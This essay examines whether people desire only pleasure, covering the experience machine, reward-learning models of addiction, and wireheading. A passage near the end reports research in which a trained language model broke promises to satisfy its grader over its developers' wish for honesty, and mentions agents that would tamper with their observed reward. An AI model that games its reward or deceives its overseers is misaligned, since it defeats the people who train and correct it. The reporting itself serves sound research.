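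*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) defends hedonism but finds this reply weak. It argues that people who are distressed by the thought of plugging in must already want more than artificial experiences. A dental patient dreads pain, but there is no pain in the tank. A woman who dreads the tank may be thinking that she will never see her sister again, which would upset her only if she cared about seeing her real sister. The hedonist could answer that the dread is irrational, like a fear of harmless spiders. But many people with that fear would gladly take a pill to cure it.

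Suppose a pill could remove all dread of the machine. A woman who had refused only because of the dread should be glad to take the pill and plug in, since she would get a lifetime of pleasure without the dread beforehand. If she refuses the pill because she doesn't want to end up in the machine, the hedonist can say that the thought of the pill is unpleasant too. To rule out that reply, someone would have to calm her without telling her why and then offer her the machine. If she calmly refused, dread could not be the explanation. If she accepted, the result would be harder to interpret, because the drug might have dulled other feelings, such as her love for her sister, along with her dread.

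A pill that makes people forget the choice tests whether they refuse because they expect to feel regret later. Yudkowsky would refuse a holodeck even with such a pill, because he is concerned with more than "my own awareness of the uncomfortable fact". He is trying to steer the future towards certain outcomes, and people living in holodecks is not one of them. His refusal therefore can't be explained by later regret, but he might still feel bad while deciding, so his answer alone doesn't refute the hedonist.

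The greater difficulty for the hedonist is that being moved by a painful thought is different from aiming to stop the pain. If a mother refuses the machine because it hurts to imagine leaving her son, the pain may be how her love for him affects her choice. If she only wanted the pain to stop, she could think about something else, or plug in and forget him.

### Did pleasure create the desire for reality?

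Silverstein prefers to explain where the desire for reality came from. He draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who argue that people come to desire what has made them happy, eventually for its own sake. He adds Henry Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism, that people who pursue only their own happiness tend not to find it. People therefore learn to care more about friendship and truth than about happiness. They learn to want contact with reality because being deceived usually ends in suffering. The machine is a rare exception to this, but people still refuse it because of a desire that normally makes them happy.

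Even if all this is true, it doesn't rescue psychological hedonism, because a desire caused by pleasure need not be a desire for pleasure. A man may want to see Naples because of his grandmother's stories, but hearing another one won't satisfy that desire. Silverstein's example is his own interest in philosophy, which may begin with the pleasure it brings and become a desire to study it for its own sake. He would then carry on even if it stopped making him happy, though repeated unpleasant experiences would eventually wear the desire away.

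Silverstein agrees with Nozick that people care about more than their experiences, and defends only hedonism about well-being. His argument does not seem to depend on psychological hedonism, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it does. He notes that, on Brandt's theory, past happiness can leave people wanting things other than happiness, such as knowledge or their children's welfare.

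Silverstein also imagines a desire that has nothing to do with pleasure. Tobacco companies put a chemical in cigarettes that makes nearly everyone want to smoke for its own sake, though nobody enjoys it. When the American Cancer Society offers a cure, people refuse it because all they want is another cigarette. He uses the case to argue that even a desire shared by nearly everyone can be a poor guide to what is good for them. But if such smokers are possible, people could have ultimate desires for something other than pleasure, and psychological hedonism would at most be a fact about how human minds happen to work.

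### Can people see their own reasons?

Someone who refuses the machine may sincerely say that she wants real friends and still be wrong about her motive. Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, argues that telling people to ignore a worry doesn't always stop it from affecting them. A better thought experiment would describe details that make the worry irrelevant. For example, it might describe a neighbour who has used a machine happily for thirty years, instead of stipulating that the machine never fails. Hewitt thinks people might then feel less negative about the machine.

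Silverstein similarly suggests that people could sample the machine before committing, but he believes most would still refuse. Weijers's survey about families with their own machines suggests that added details can change some people's minds but not everyone's. That is a good reason not to trust Nozick's original story too much.

Hewitt also doubts that intuitions against hedonism are reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, people answer thought experiments before reflecting, and later reflection may not show them where their answers came from. This weakens the case against hedonism but doesn't support hedonism, because someone who thinks he would accept for the pleasure can be as mistaken about his reason as someone who thinks she refused for her friends' sake. To explain her refusal, the hedonist also needs some evidence that an unconscious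 desire for pleasure made her turn down the more pleasant life.

Finally, Hewitt argues that treating other things as ends in themselves may be the best way to get pleasure, so hedonism could justify doing so. This resembles Sidgwick's paradox, and psychological hedonists can't use either one, because if people come to treat friendship as an end, they want something besides pleasure.

### Could any choice count against the hedonist?

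The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. A hedonist can say that she expected a joyful afterlife, or half a second of pleasure at her own heroism. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports Sober and Wilson's view that social psychologists have failed to prove that altruism exists, because a critic can invent a psychological reward for the helper whenever one person helps another.

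If a hedonist can explain every possible choice, the explanations predict nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this problem to Karl Popper's complaint that no observation could refute psychoanalysis. In its example, a man must decide whether to go to wrestling training, which he expects to damage his knees, or stay home and eat linguine. Whichever he does, a hedonist can say he did it for pleasure.

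This flexibility also undermines the argument from direct stimulation. A choice is evidence for hedonism only if it is more likely under hedonism than under a rival view. If hedonism fits refusing the machine as well as accepting it, then accepting it doesn't support hedonism either. A hedonist who wants to use Stock's pills as evidence therefore has to say in advance what would count against the theory. They could predict, for instance, that most people will accept the machine once they feel calm, or will sign up to enter it in ten years, and count it against hedonism if most still refuse.

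One version of psychological hedonism allows people to desire things other than pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire basic if a person has it regardless of what they think it will lead to. A hedonist can then say that people do want esteem or knowledge, but only because they think these will bring pleasure, and that every basic desire is for pleasure itself. This claim is hard to test, because the soldier would behave the same way whether or not her wish to save her comrades was basic. Some philosophers have therefore looked for an argument against hedonism that doesn't depend on what anyone would choose.

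### Butler's argument from appetite

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, published the best-known argument of this kind in his *Fifteen Sermons* in 1729. He observed that people enjoy eating food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone, and he thought this was because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. He concluded that taking pleasure in a thing requires a desire for it, so the desire can't be merely a desire for the pleasure. David Hume later extended the point to the love of fame and the desire for revenge.

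Sober thinks the argument fails for two reasons. Some pleasures don't require an earlier desire, since a person can enjoy the smell of violets without having wanted to smell anything. And even where the desire does come before the pleasure, something else may come before the desire. Butler's account of a meal is:

desire for food → eating → pleasure

A hedonist can accept this and add one more step at the beginning:

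desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Suppose a bored man takes up birdwatching because he wants some fun. He soon longs to see a bittern, a shy marsh bird, and is delighted when he does. As Butler says, he would not have been delighted if he hadn't wanted to see one. But he might have wanted to see one only for the fun of it. Butler has a good argument against the crude view that people desire nothing except pleasure, but not against the view that all their basic desires are for pleasure.

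The experience machine is meant to settle what Butler's argument leaves open. If the birdwatcher wants to see a bittern only for fun, he should be just as happy with a simulated one that is equally fun. If he insists on a real bird, the hedonist must explain this by one of the reasons above, such as dread or distrust.

### Would evolution have produced hedonist parents?

Sober and Wilson don't think that Nozick or Butler refutes psychological hedonism. In *Unto Others* they argue instead that natural selection is unlikely to have made people hedonists. Their example is parental care, which humans provide for many years and which parents could hardly have left to chance. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, sets out three ways in which a parent's mind might produce it:

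| Kind of parent | What she ultimately wants | What makes her help |
|---|---|---|
| Cares directly | To do what helps her child most | She believes a certain action will help most |
| Avoids future pain | Pleasure and no pain for herself | She also believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't help |
| Relieves present pain | Pleasure and no pain for herself | Her child's need distresses her, and she also believes that helping will end the distress |

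Sober and Wilson see no reason why direct care would have used more energy or been harder to evolve, but they expect it to be more reliable. A parent who wants to relieve her own pain might sometimes believe her child is in trouble but feel no distress. Her feelings would also have to be the right strength. Seeing her child do well, for example, would have to please her more than chocolate ice cream does.

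Stich replies that fear depends on feelings in the same way and works well enough. People have to fear a tiger on the path far more than stubbing a toe as they run, and natural selection produced that difference. Sober and Wilson also suggest that a parent with both kinds of motive would be more reliable than one with only the hedonistic kind, because each motive could back up the other. Stich answers that backups have drawbacks and that organisms often evolve without them, as people did with no backup for a failing heart.

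He takes another of their arguments more seriously. Suppose a hedonist mother gets up to comfort her baby and finds that she feels no better afterwards. If this keeps happening, she should learn that helping doesn't bring her the relief she wants, and become less inclined to help. Feeling no better gives a mother who cares directly about the baby no reason to help less, because she wasn't helping in order to feel better.

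Stich thinks this argument is powerful but has a gap, because it assumes that the hedonist mother's belief about helping is an ordinary one that experience can change. Minds also seem to contain belief-like states that are much harder to change. On Noam Chomsky's theory of language, for example, people follow grammatical rules they can't state, and adopting a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they talk. If evolution had given parents a similarly fixed assumption that they would feel bad unless they helped, a hedonist mother could help her children as reliably as one who cared about them directly. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled this out, not that parents are like this.

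His reply works better for a mother who avoids future pain than for one who relieves present pain. Even if the second mother could never doubt that comforting the baby would end her distress, she could also end it by walking out of earshot or having a drink. A stimulation device would make that even easier. For her to comfort the baby reliably, evolution would also have had to make these alternatives unattractive.

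The mother who avoids future pain might refuse the device. If she could not stop assuming that she would feel bad unless she helped her child, she would not believe its makers' promise of bliss, however convincing it was. A hedonist could then explain her refusal. But a mother who loved her child for the child's own sake would also refuse, so we would need evidence about how their minds produced the choice to tell them apart.

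## Why would creatures trained by reward want anything but reward?

Sober and Wilson asked which motives evolution would have given parents. People also acquire new wants during their own lives, and reward seems to play a large part in how they do. A boy whose family laughs at his impressions does more of them, and twenty years later he may be a comedian. If reward taught him to want to perform, it can seem that he wanted reward all along, and that an electrode would have satisfied him just as well. The same reasoning would apply to everyone who learns this way, so psychological hedonists could cite the biology of learning as support.

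But in learning theory the reward signal is whatever strengthens the behaviour that came before it, whether or not anyone feels it. Such a signal could have made the boy increasingly keen to perform without making him want the signal itself, which he had never heard of. Silverstein similarly thinks that pleasure can create desires for things other than pleasure. Whether reward works like this depends on what it changes in the learner.

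### Learning from errors

Many researchers describe reward learning with a method from computer science called temporal-difference learning. The learner estimates how much reward each situation, or state, will lead to. This estimate is called the state's value, and the learner corrects it when things turn out better or worse than expected. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine. Someone who pays for one soda and gets two will be more willing to use the machine again, and someone who gets none will be less willing. Someone who gets exactly one has nothing to learn but still enjoys the drink.

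The difference between what happened and what the learner expected is the prediction error:

error = reward + discounted value of the next state − value of the present state

The discount makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learner then multiplies the error by a fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to the value of the present state.

Suppose a learner assigns a value of 5 to a familiar activity and 0 to a stimulation device it has never tried. Each use of the device gives a reward of 10, no further states follow, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, which raises the device's value by 1. The second is 10 + 0 − 1 = 9, which raises it by 0.9.

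| Use of the device | Value before | Error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 3rd | 1.9 | 8.1 | 2.71 |
| 6th | 4.10 | 5.90 | 4.69 |
| 7th | 4.69 | 5.31 | 5.22 |
| 20th | 8.65 | 1.35 | 8.78 |

The device's value passes 5 at the seventh use. A learner that always chose the option with the higher value would not have used the device those seven times without some other cause, such as curiosity, an accident or pressure from a friend. After that, it would choose the device every time. A learner can therefore have no tendency to choose a device before trying it and a strong tendency afterwards. Yudkowsky could likewise be right that he doesn't want Stock's pills, even if he would keep taking them once he started. Which of those preferences should count is a separate question.

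The outcome also depends on how the learner turns values into choices. If it chose in proportion to value, it would pick the device one time in six after a single use, when the device would have a value of 1 and the familiar activity a value of 5. In the long run the device's value would rise to 10, but the learner would still pick the familiar activity a third of the time. Premise 2 would then be false of this learner, even though the device gives twice as much reward.

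The next state matters when a reward takes several steps to reach. Suppose the device is in a drawer, opening the drawer gives no reward, and the discount multiplies later value by 0.9. After the seventh use, opening the drawer produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5.22 − 0, or about 4.7, and the drawer's value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.47. With repetition, value spreads back from the device to whatever usually comes before it.

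The theory of learning from prediction errors began as a theory about machines. In 1992 Wolfram Schultz and his team reported that dopamine cells fire in a burst when an animal gets a surprising reward, but not when a cue has already predicted it. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues realised that the prediction error in the theory behaves the same way.

### A drug that learning cannot cancel

An ordinary reward stops producing an error once the learner expects it. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, asked what would happen if a drug raised dopamine chemically, whatever the learner expected. The brain would then register every dose as better than expected. In his model, the error is whichever of these is larger:

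ordinary error + *D*, or *D* alone

Here *D* is the dopamine surge that the drug causes directly. The error never falls below *D*, so learning cannot cancel it.

If the device in the example has a *D* of 1, its value passes 10, the reward it actually gives, at the twenty-third use. The value then rises by 0.1 with each use, reaching about 20 after 123 uses. The learner would then choose the device over an activity with a reward of 15. Redish's simulations used a surge of only 2.5% of the reward, and the simulated learner still chose the drug more often as it gained experience.

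The replacement test can also fail in this way. If a biologist left her laboratory for such a device, we could not conclude that the device gave her more reward than research did, let alone that she had done research for the reward.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows without limit, because the body compensates for repeated doses. When he made the simulated learner's response to dopamine weaken with each dose, the values stayed finite and the results were otherwise similar.

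Tests of the model have given mixed results. It predicts two bursts of dopamine in an experienced animal, one at the cue and one at the drug. Aragona and colleagues found both in 2009, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. But in 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. According to the model, each further dose, however small, should have made the remaining lever more valuable. Redish accepts that the data did not fit this prediction.

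The model also predicts that blocking should not occur with a drug that always produces an error. In blocking, a rat that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light later added to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. If the drug replaces the food, the rat should learn about the light anyway. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (Dezfouli and colleagues, 2009) revises the model so that long drug use raises the level a reward has to exceed, and this version predicts blocking with cocaine.

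Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, thought nicotine would be a fairer test than cocaine, because nicotine increases the bursts of dopamine that seem to signal the prediction error, while cocaine mostly slows dopamine's removal. They trained rats with food or nicotine, then measured how often each rat pressed a lever that turned on the second cue, compared with a lever that did nothing. Among the rats trained with food, those with no earlier cue for it made 69% of their presses on the working lever, compared with 59% for those that already had one. This difference is the usual sign of blocking. With nicotine the figures were 55% and 57%, so there was no sign of blocking.

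However, neither nicotine figure was clearly above the 50% expected if the rats had learned nothing, and an experiment can't detect blocking if there was no learning to block. The best evidence for Redish comes from only seven rats, the ones that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. They made 74% of their presses for the second. He suggests that his model may describe only the minority of animals that lose control over a drug. That would fit the few rats in Cantin and colleagues' laboratory that preferred cocaine to sweet water, but nobody knows whether the two minorities are alike.

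Electrical stimulation fits the model less well than one might expect. The model implies that experienced users should become less and less sensitive to a drug's price. As cost rose in Redish's simulations, choices of the drug fell about half as steeply as choices of a natural reward. But Hursh and Natelson's rats gave up current sooner than food when both required more presses, even though current in the reward system ought to be an even clearer case than a drug. This is a demanding test of the model, since rats need food to live.

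### What the desires are for

Even a complete theory of reward learning would not settle what the learner desires. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder observes that a desire normally moves a person to act, brings pleasure when satisfied, and plays a part in reward learning. Many philosophers think the first of these is the essential feature of desire, but Schroeder thinks it is the third.

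On his theory, a mother wants her daughter to pass an exam if her brain treats the daughter's passing as a reward, so that learning of it tends to set off a reward signal. The reward system makes this a desire, but she desires her daughter's success, not the signal. She would desire the signal only if her brain also treated a thought about the signal as a reward, and most people have never thought about it.

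Schroeder also holds that pleasure is a sense that one's desires are being satisfied better than expected. If so, a drug that causes euphoria is like a faulty fuel gauge that reads full no matter how much fuel is in the tank. A person might still come to want the drug, but the euphoria would not mean that she had got anything else she wanted.

An awkward consequence of his theory is that a creature that acted and felt exactly as people do, but could not learn from reward, would have no desires. Anyone who finds this hard to believe may think that reward learning usually accompanies desire but is not the same thing.

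A hedonist could also ask why the mother's brain treats the exam result as a reward. The learning formula takes the reward as given, and Juechems and Summerfield regard the origin of a living creature's rewards as an open problem in *Where does value come from?* Perhaps good news about her daughter became rewarding because it used to come with hugs and a special dinner. That would explain how she acquired the desire, but she could still have it after the dinners stopped.

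Peter Carruthers concedes more to hedonism in *Human Motives* (2024), where he argues that people decide by imagining their options and responding to each with some pleasure or displeasure, which lets them compare options of very different kinds. A man choosing between a week in Naples and a week with his brother imagines both and feels more pleasure at one. He doesn't have to predict that he will enjoy that week more, because the pleasure is already part of how he thinks of it. This resembles Sober and Wilson's suggestion that people might refuse the experience machine because imagining it feels bad.

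Carruthers thinks this would support hedonism if pleasure were a feeling that people sought for its own goodness. He argues instead that pleasure represents its object as good, much as vision represents a tomato as red. A cook who picks the tomato that looks ripest wants a ripe tomato, not the look of one. In the same way, a man who feels warmly about seeing his brother wants to see his brother. He concludes that people can act from real concern for others and from duty, even though pleasure and displeasure enter into all their decisions.

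Carruthers's view explains why someone might reject direct stimulation, because the current would make things seem good without making them better. But many people still want pleasure when they know it's artificial, whereas a traveller stops walking towards an oasis on learning that it's a mirage. Just over half the people in Hindriks and Douven's survey wanted the daily pleasure pill, although they knew the pleasure would come from the pill and not from their lives getting better. Carruthers can allow for this, since someone can regard pleasure itself as one of the good things, but it suggests that pleasure is more than a sign of something else.

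### The argument from hard drugs

AI safety researcher Alex Turner reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how learning works. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes going for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever led to it, probably thoughts such as "The pizza shop is nearby" and the routines for paying and lifting a slice. Few people go for pizza thinking that it will activate their reward circuitry, so the reward does little to strengthen an interest in reward. Someone who did think that way would gradually come to care about reward for its own sake.

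Turner argues that training by reward favours an interest in anything that reliably accompanies reward as much as an interest in reward itself. This answers the objection that training must favour learners that aim at reward, since they would get the most of it. If a robot gets a reward for putting away rubbish in a blue room, its training is equally consistent with an interest in rubbish, in blue walls or in the reward. Turner adds that evolution selected creatures for passing on their genes but did not produce creatures with that aim. The popularity of contraception supports this point.

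Turner uses people's avoidance of hard drugs as evidence. There are mathematical proofs that certain learning methods always end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. If those proofs applied to people, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, everyone would eventually travel there and take it. The proofs don't apply to people because they assume that the learner tries everything, and a real creature that did so would soon die. Likewise, the device in the worked example keeps its value of 0 until someone tries it.

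People may also avoid the drug on purpose. Someone who has learned to care about her dogs can foresee that she would neglect them if she became addicted. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't choose direct stimulation.

The hard drugs example supports his first point better than his second. It shows that a large reward doesn't automatically attract someone who has never had it. But people also avoid cocaine because it is illegal, expensive and bad for the heart, and because addicts are often miserable. A hedonist would avoid it for the same reasons. To show that people avoid the drug because of the dogs, we would need a safe, legal drug with no hangover, which is roughly what Stock's pills are meant to be.

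In a 2023 note, Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without building a model of the world and planning with it. People do plan, so applying the argument to them would also require an account of planning.

### Planners who can foresee reward

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes imagines an agent that makes plans to satisfy its desires and a simple-minded demon that edits those desires. When a reward is larger or smaller than the agent's desires would suggest, the demon makes whatever the agent is thinking about more or less attractive. The demon, which stands for learning from prediction errors, doesn't understand the world, and the agent has no direct access to the rule that decides what is rewarding.

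Such an agent can come to want many things, including reward itself if it happens to be thinking about reward at the right moment. Byrnes gives several reasons why that desire will probably be weak, one of which he calls "Finders Keepers". A child learns early that eating candy leads to a certain reward. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain go with the same reward. By then the candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error to make the thought of brain signals attractive. This is another example of blocking, with candy as the tone and the brain signal as the light.

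Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive for reward from a strong one. A creature with the weak drive wants more reward if nothing else is at stake, while one with the strong drive cares about nothing else. He thinks nearly everyone has something like the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one. This fits the surveys, in which many people would accept a pleasant pill but fewer would give up reality for a machine.

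Both his account and the worked example are open to the objection that a planner could understand the device and seek it without having tried it. People take a new painkiller because a doctor says it works, and book holidays in countries they have never visited. Even Mike Robinson and Berridge's rats, once they craved salt, went straight to a lever they had always avoided. Someone who believes that a device gives a reward of 10 has no obvious reason to behave as if its value were 0.

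Whether a creature trained by reward would want only reward depends on how it ranks its plans. Suppose two biologists both predict that Stock's pill would produce a reward signal of 10 and that an hour of research would produce 5. One ranks her plans by the signal she expects, so she takes the pill. The other has learned to care about finding things out and ranks her plans by that. She sees no value in the pill because it wouldn't help her discover anything. Knowing what the pill does doesn't determine which ranking a person uses, and years of reward could have led to either one.

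Ring and Orseau studied artificial agents of the first kind by giving them access to a "delusion box" that could increase the reward they observed. They showed that agents designed to maximize reward would choose to use it (discussed in Hibbard 2013, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*). A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's limit on his own claim doesn't exclude such agents, because a training method that can't plan may still produce a learner that plans to get reward, just as evolution, which can't plan, produced people who can.

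There is some evidence that training can push a learner toward seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewarded finishing the task, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. In a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise, the late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later training had therefore made the model more likely to do what the grader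 rewarded over what the company's leaders wanted. The result comes from a single run without safety training, and the test doesn't show whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

People may differ from such a model, and from each other, in how they rank their plans. A commenter on Byrnes's *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* expects that a mathematician would refuse a drug that made them feel they had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem then unsolved. The commenter argues that because people are not magical, some ordinary combination of learning methods must be able to produce that refusal.

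The same person may judge some plans by the pleasure they bring and others by their result. Turner guesses in a footnote that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He says that if people simply aimed at having eaten pizza, they would choose the pizza. A mathematician could therefore be willing to give up her dinner for the pleasure of eating it, but not a proof for the pleasure of finding it, even though she learned to want both through reward.

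## Does the verdict of people who have tried it count for more?

Suppose everyone who tries a stimulation device keeps it and says nothing else compares. They could tell Yudkowsky that he is in no position to refuse Stock's pills, because he has never taken one. They know what both research and the device are like, while he knows only research.

### Mill's test

The best-known version of this reasoning is in *Utilitarianism*, by the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill says that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. He counts that pleasure as higher in quality if they would choose it even though it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other.

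Mill was defending hedonism against critics who called it "a doctrine worthy only of swine". He was sure that people who knew both bodily and mental pleasures would choose a life that used their minds. He thought a fool who disagreed knew only his own side of the question.

Yudkowsky seems to know only life without the device, while its users know both, and Mill treats the judgment of people who know both as final. He points out that even to find out which of two pains is sharper, we can only ask people who have felt them. The users might also meet his stronger condition. If they kept using the device although it left them restless between sessions, and would not give it up for any amount of research, Mill would have to rank lying still with an electrode above science.

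But Mill was asking which pleasure is better "merely as a pleasure". Yudkowsky granted that the pills might be more fun than research, so he and the users may agree on that. Mill would have seen little left to discuss, since he believed that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. Anyone who wants to use the device to establish a belief like this can't assume it when interpreting what the users say.

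Mill also required his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. He had to explain why many people who are full of noble enthusiasm when young become lazy and selfish later, although they have known both ways of living. He answered that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they settled for the lower ones. He called this capacity "a very tender plant", which soon dies in most young people if their work and company give it no exercise. A biologist who had spent five years on the device might likewise have lost her ability to enjoy research.

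Mill could use his answer to disqualify any judge whose verdict he disliked. If preferring the device were enough to prove that a user could no longer enjoy research, no verdict could ever favour the device. We would need separate evidence that she had lost this ability, such as no longer being delighted by an unexpected result when the device is off. People who refuse the device must also be able to enjoy what they are judging, so someone who can hardly feel pleasure because of severe depression is not a competent judge of bliss.

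### Being glad afterwards

People often make decisions by asking what they will be glad of later. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) describes a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. Harman realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and took this as a good reason to work. But she would not take a drug that warped her perceptions so that she made terrible choices and felt happy with them, even though she would then be glad she had taken it.

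Harman considers a principle that people should now prefer whatever they will reasonably prefer later, unless they will then be worse placed to know the facts or judge what matters. Users of a reward-stimulation device might well be worse placed. Each use may strengthen the device's pull, so their preference partly reflects how often they have used it. They may also remember that they enjoyed research but not what enjoying it was like, or they may never think about research at all. Similarly, someone in a hot bath on a January evening is a poor judge of whether a walk would be pleasant, even if she has been on hundreds of walks.

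Being glad of a choice can mislead people about whether it was the right one, even when nothing has impaired their judgement. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child. The girl can foresee that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but if she waited, she would be glad of that too. The same reasoning would therefore support both having a child now and waiting. Similarly, a user and Yudkowsky may both be glad of their choices at eighty, although only the user took the pill.

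### Willing and unwilling users

A user might also keep the device out of a compulsion she doesn't endorse. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting a particular desire to move you. He imagined three drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. One hates his addiction and always fights it in vain. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A third is delighted with his addiction and would do whatever he could to restore it if it weakened.

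Users of a stimulation device could differ in the same ways:

| User | What she thinks of her craving | What she would do if it faded |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | She hates it | Give up the device |
| Wanton | She has no view of it | Whatever she then felt most inclined to do |
| Willing | She is delighted with it | Try to bring it back |

All three users keep the device, and all three could say that nothing else compares. The unwilling user might add that she wishes she had never tried it. Portenoy's patient sounded like the unwilling user when she begged others to limit her access to her stimulator, but less so when she demanded it back. If most users are unwilling, the fact that they all keep the device doesn't count in its favor.

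The willing user's verdict deserves more weight than the unwilling user's, because she endorses the desire that moves her. Frankfurt says that the willing addict takes the drug freely, although his will is not free, since he would take it whether or not he wanted to be an addict. But the device may have produced the user's endorsement. Frankfurt puts no essential restriction on how people come to endorse a desire, and allows that they may do so capriciously. His distinction between willing and unwilling addicts can therefore show whether a user is acting against her own wishes, but not whether she learned something from the device or was simply changed by it.

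### Is the person who refuses only guessing?

People who have never tried the device also have trouble judging it. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it. They love it and would never go back, but they say no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that you can't choose rationally by comparing how the two lives would feel, because you can't know how life as a vampire feels until you are one. She also thinks relying only on your friends' testimony is suspect, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

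*Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and that also changes what they care about. Paul thinks having a first child is often like this. She advises people facing such a choice to decide whether they want to discover who they will become. On her view, neither Yudkowsky nor the device's users can claim to know best, because he can't know what the device is like and using it has changed their preferences.

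Several philosophers think Paul is too pessimistic about testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, although nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that someone who looks because everyone else had a good experience isn't choosing based on what the experience is like, and that in important personal decisions people need to judge an experience's value for themselves.

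Testimony is also less useful to someone who differs from the people giving it. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of the people who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't conclude that she has an even chance of finding childbirth miraculous. A scientist who loved her work would have the same difficulty if the device's first users had all been ill or bored. She would have less difficulty if plenty of happy scientists had tried the device and kept it.

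Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what others report. She considers the objection that parents are biased because they are glad their own children exist. Users of a reward stimulation device would not have that bias, but craving might bias them instead.

Paul's argument affects some refusals more than others. A man who turns down the device because he expects endless bliss to be dull is guessing how it feels, and he may be wrong. Yudkowsky refuses the pill because taking it produces no discoveries, and he can know that without trying it. But he can't know whether he would still care about discoveries afterwards.

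### Making sure never to start

In *You misunderstand wireheading*, thesolarprincess argues that a device gains its pull only through use. If so, the time to refuse it is before using it at all. Yudkowsky's policy is to make sure he never takes the pills, and whether that is reasonable depends on what he thinks would be wrong with the preference he would have after taking them.

A man who gives his host his car keys before his first drink has a good reason to restrict what he can do later, because he expects to believe wrongly, once he is drunk, that he is fit to drive. Now imagine a student who despises golf and makes his friends promise never to let him play, because he has noticed that people who take it up tend to love it. If he took it up, he would simply enjoy it, without holding false beliefs or fighting a craving, so he is only protecting his present tastes.

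People can therefore reasonably bind themselves against using the device if they expect it to give them false beliefs, a compulsion they would hate, or a poor memory of what they had given up. They have a further reason if the change would be hard to reverse or if others depend on them. A father might refuse even a week on a device that made him indifferent to his daughter, even if his judgement afterwards were sound. If none of these problems applies, Yudkowsky's policy looks more like the student's.

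He could object that his love of discovery is not a taste like a dislike of golf. He says that becoming a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's potential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist. He believes the change would corrupt his judgement. The socialist may be right, but the student could say the same about golf, so neither man's conviction shows that his later self would be mistaken.

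St. Jules (2024), in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, defends refusing such a change without assuming that the later self would be mistaken. The paper adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines a pill that would make him abandon his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. In St. Jules's version, the pill would leave him happier, with no false beliefs, and wanting only to read about science. St. Jules argues that wants Arneson would have only if he took the pill should not outweigh the ones he already has. Refusing the pill differs from never saving for retirement, which neglects wants a person will have anyway. If Arneson refuses, the wants the pill would have created never exist, so none of them go unsatisfied.

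This argument supports Yudkowsky, but it may also dismiss verdicts that should count. A couple's love for a particular child will also exist only if they have that child. St. Jules can say that many couples already want to love a child, but some people who never wanted children are very glad they had them, and it seems odd to give their gladness no weight.

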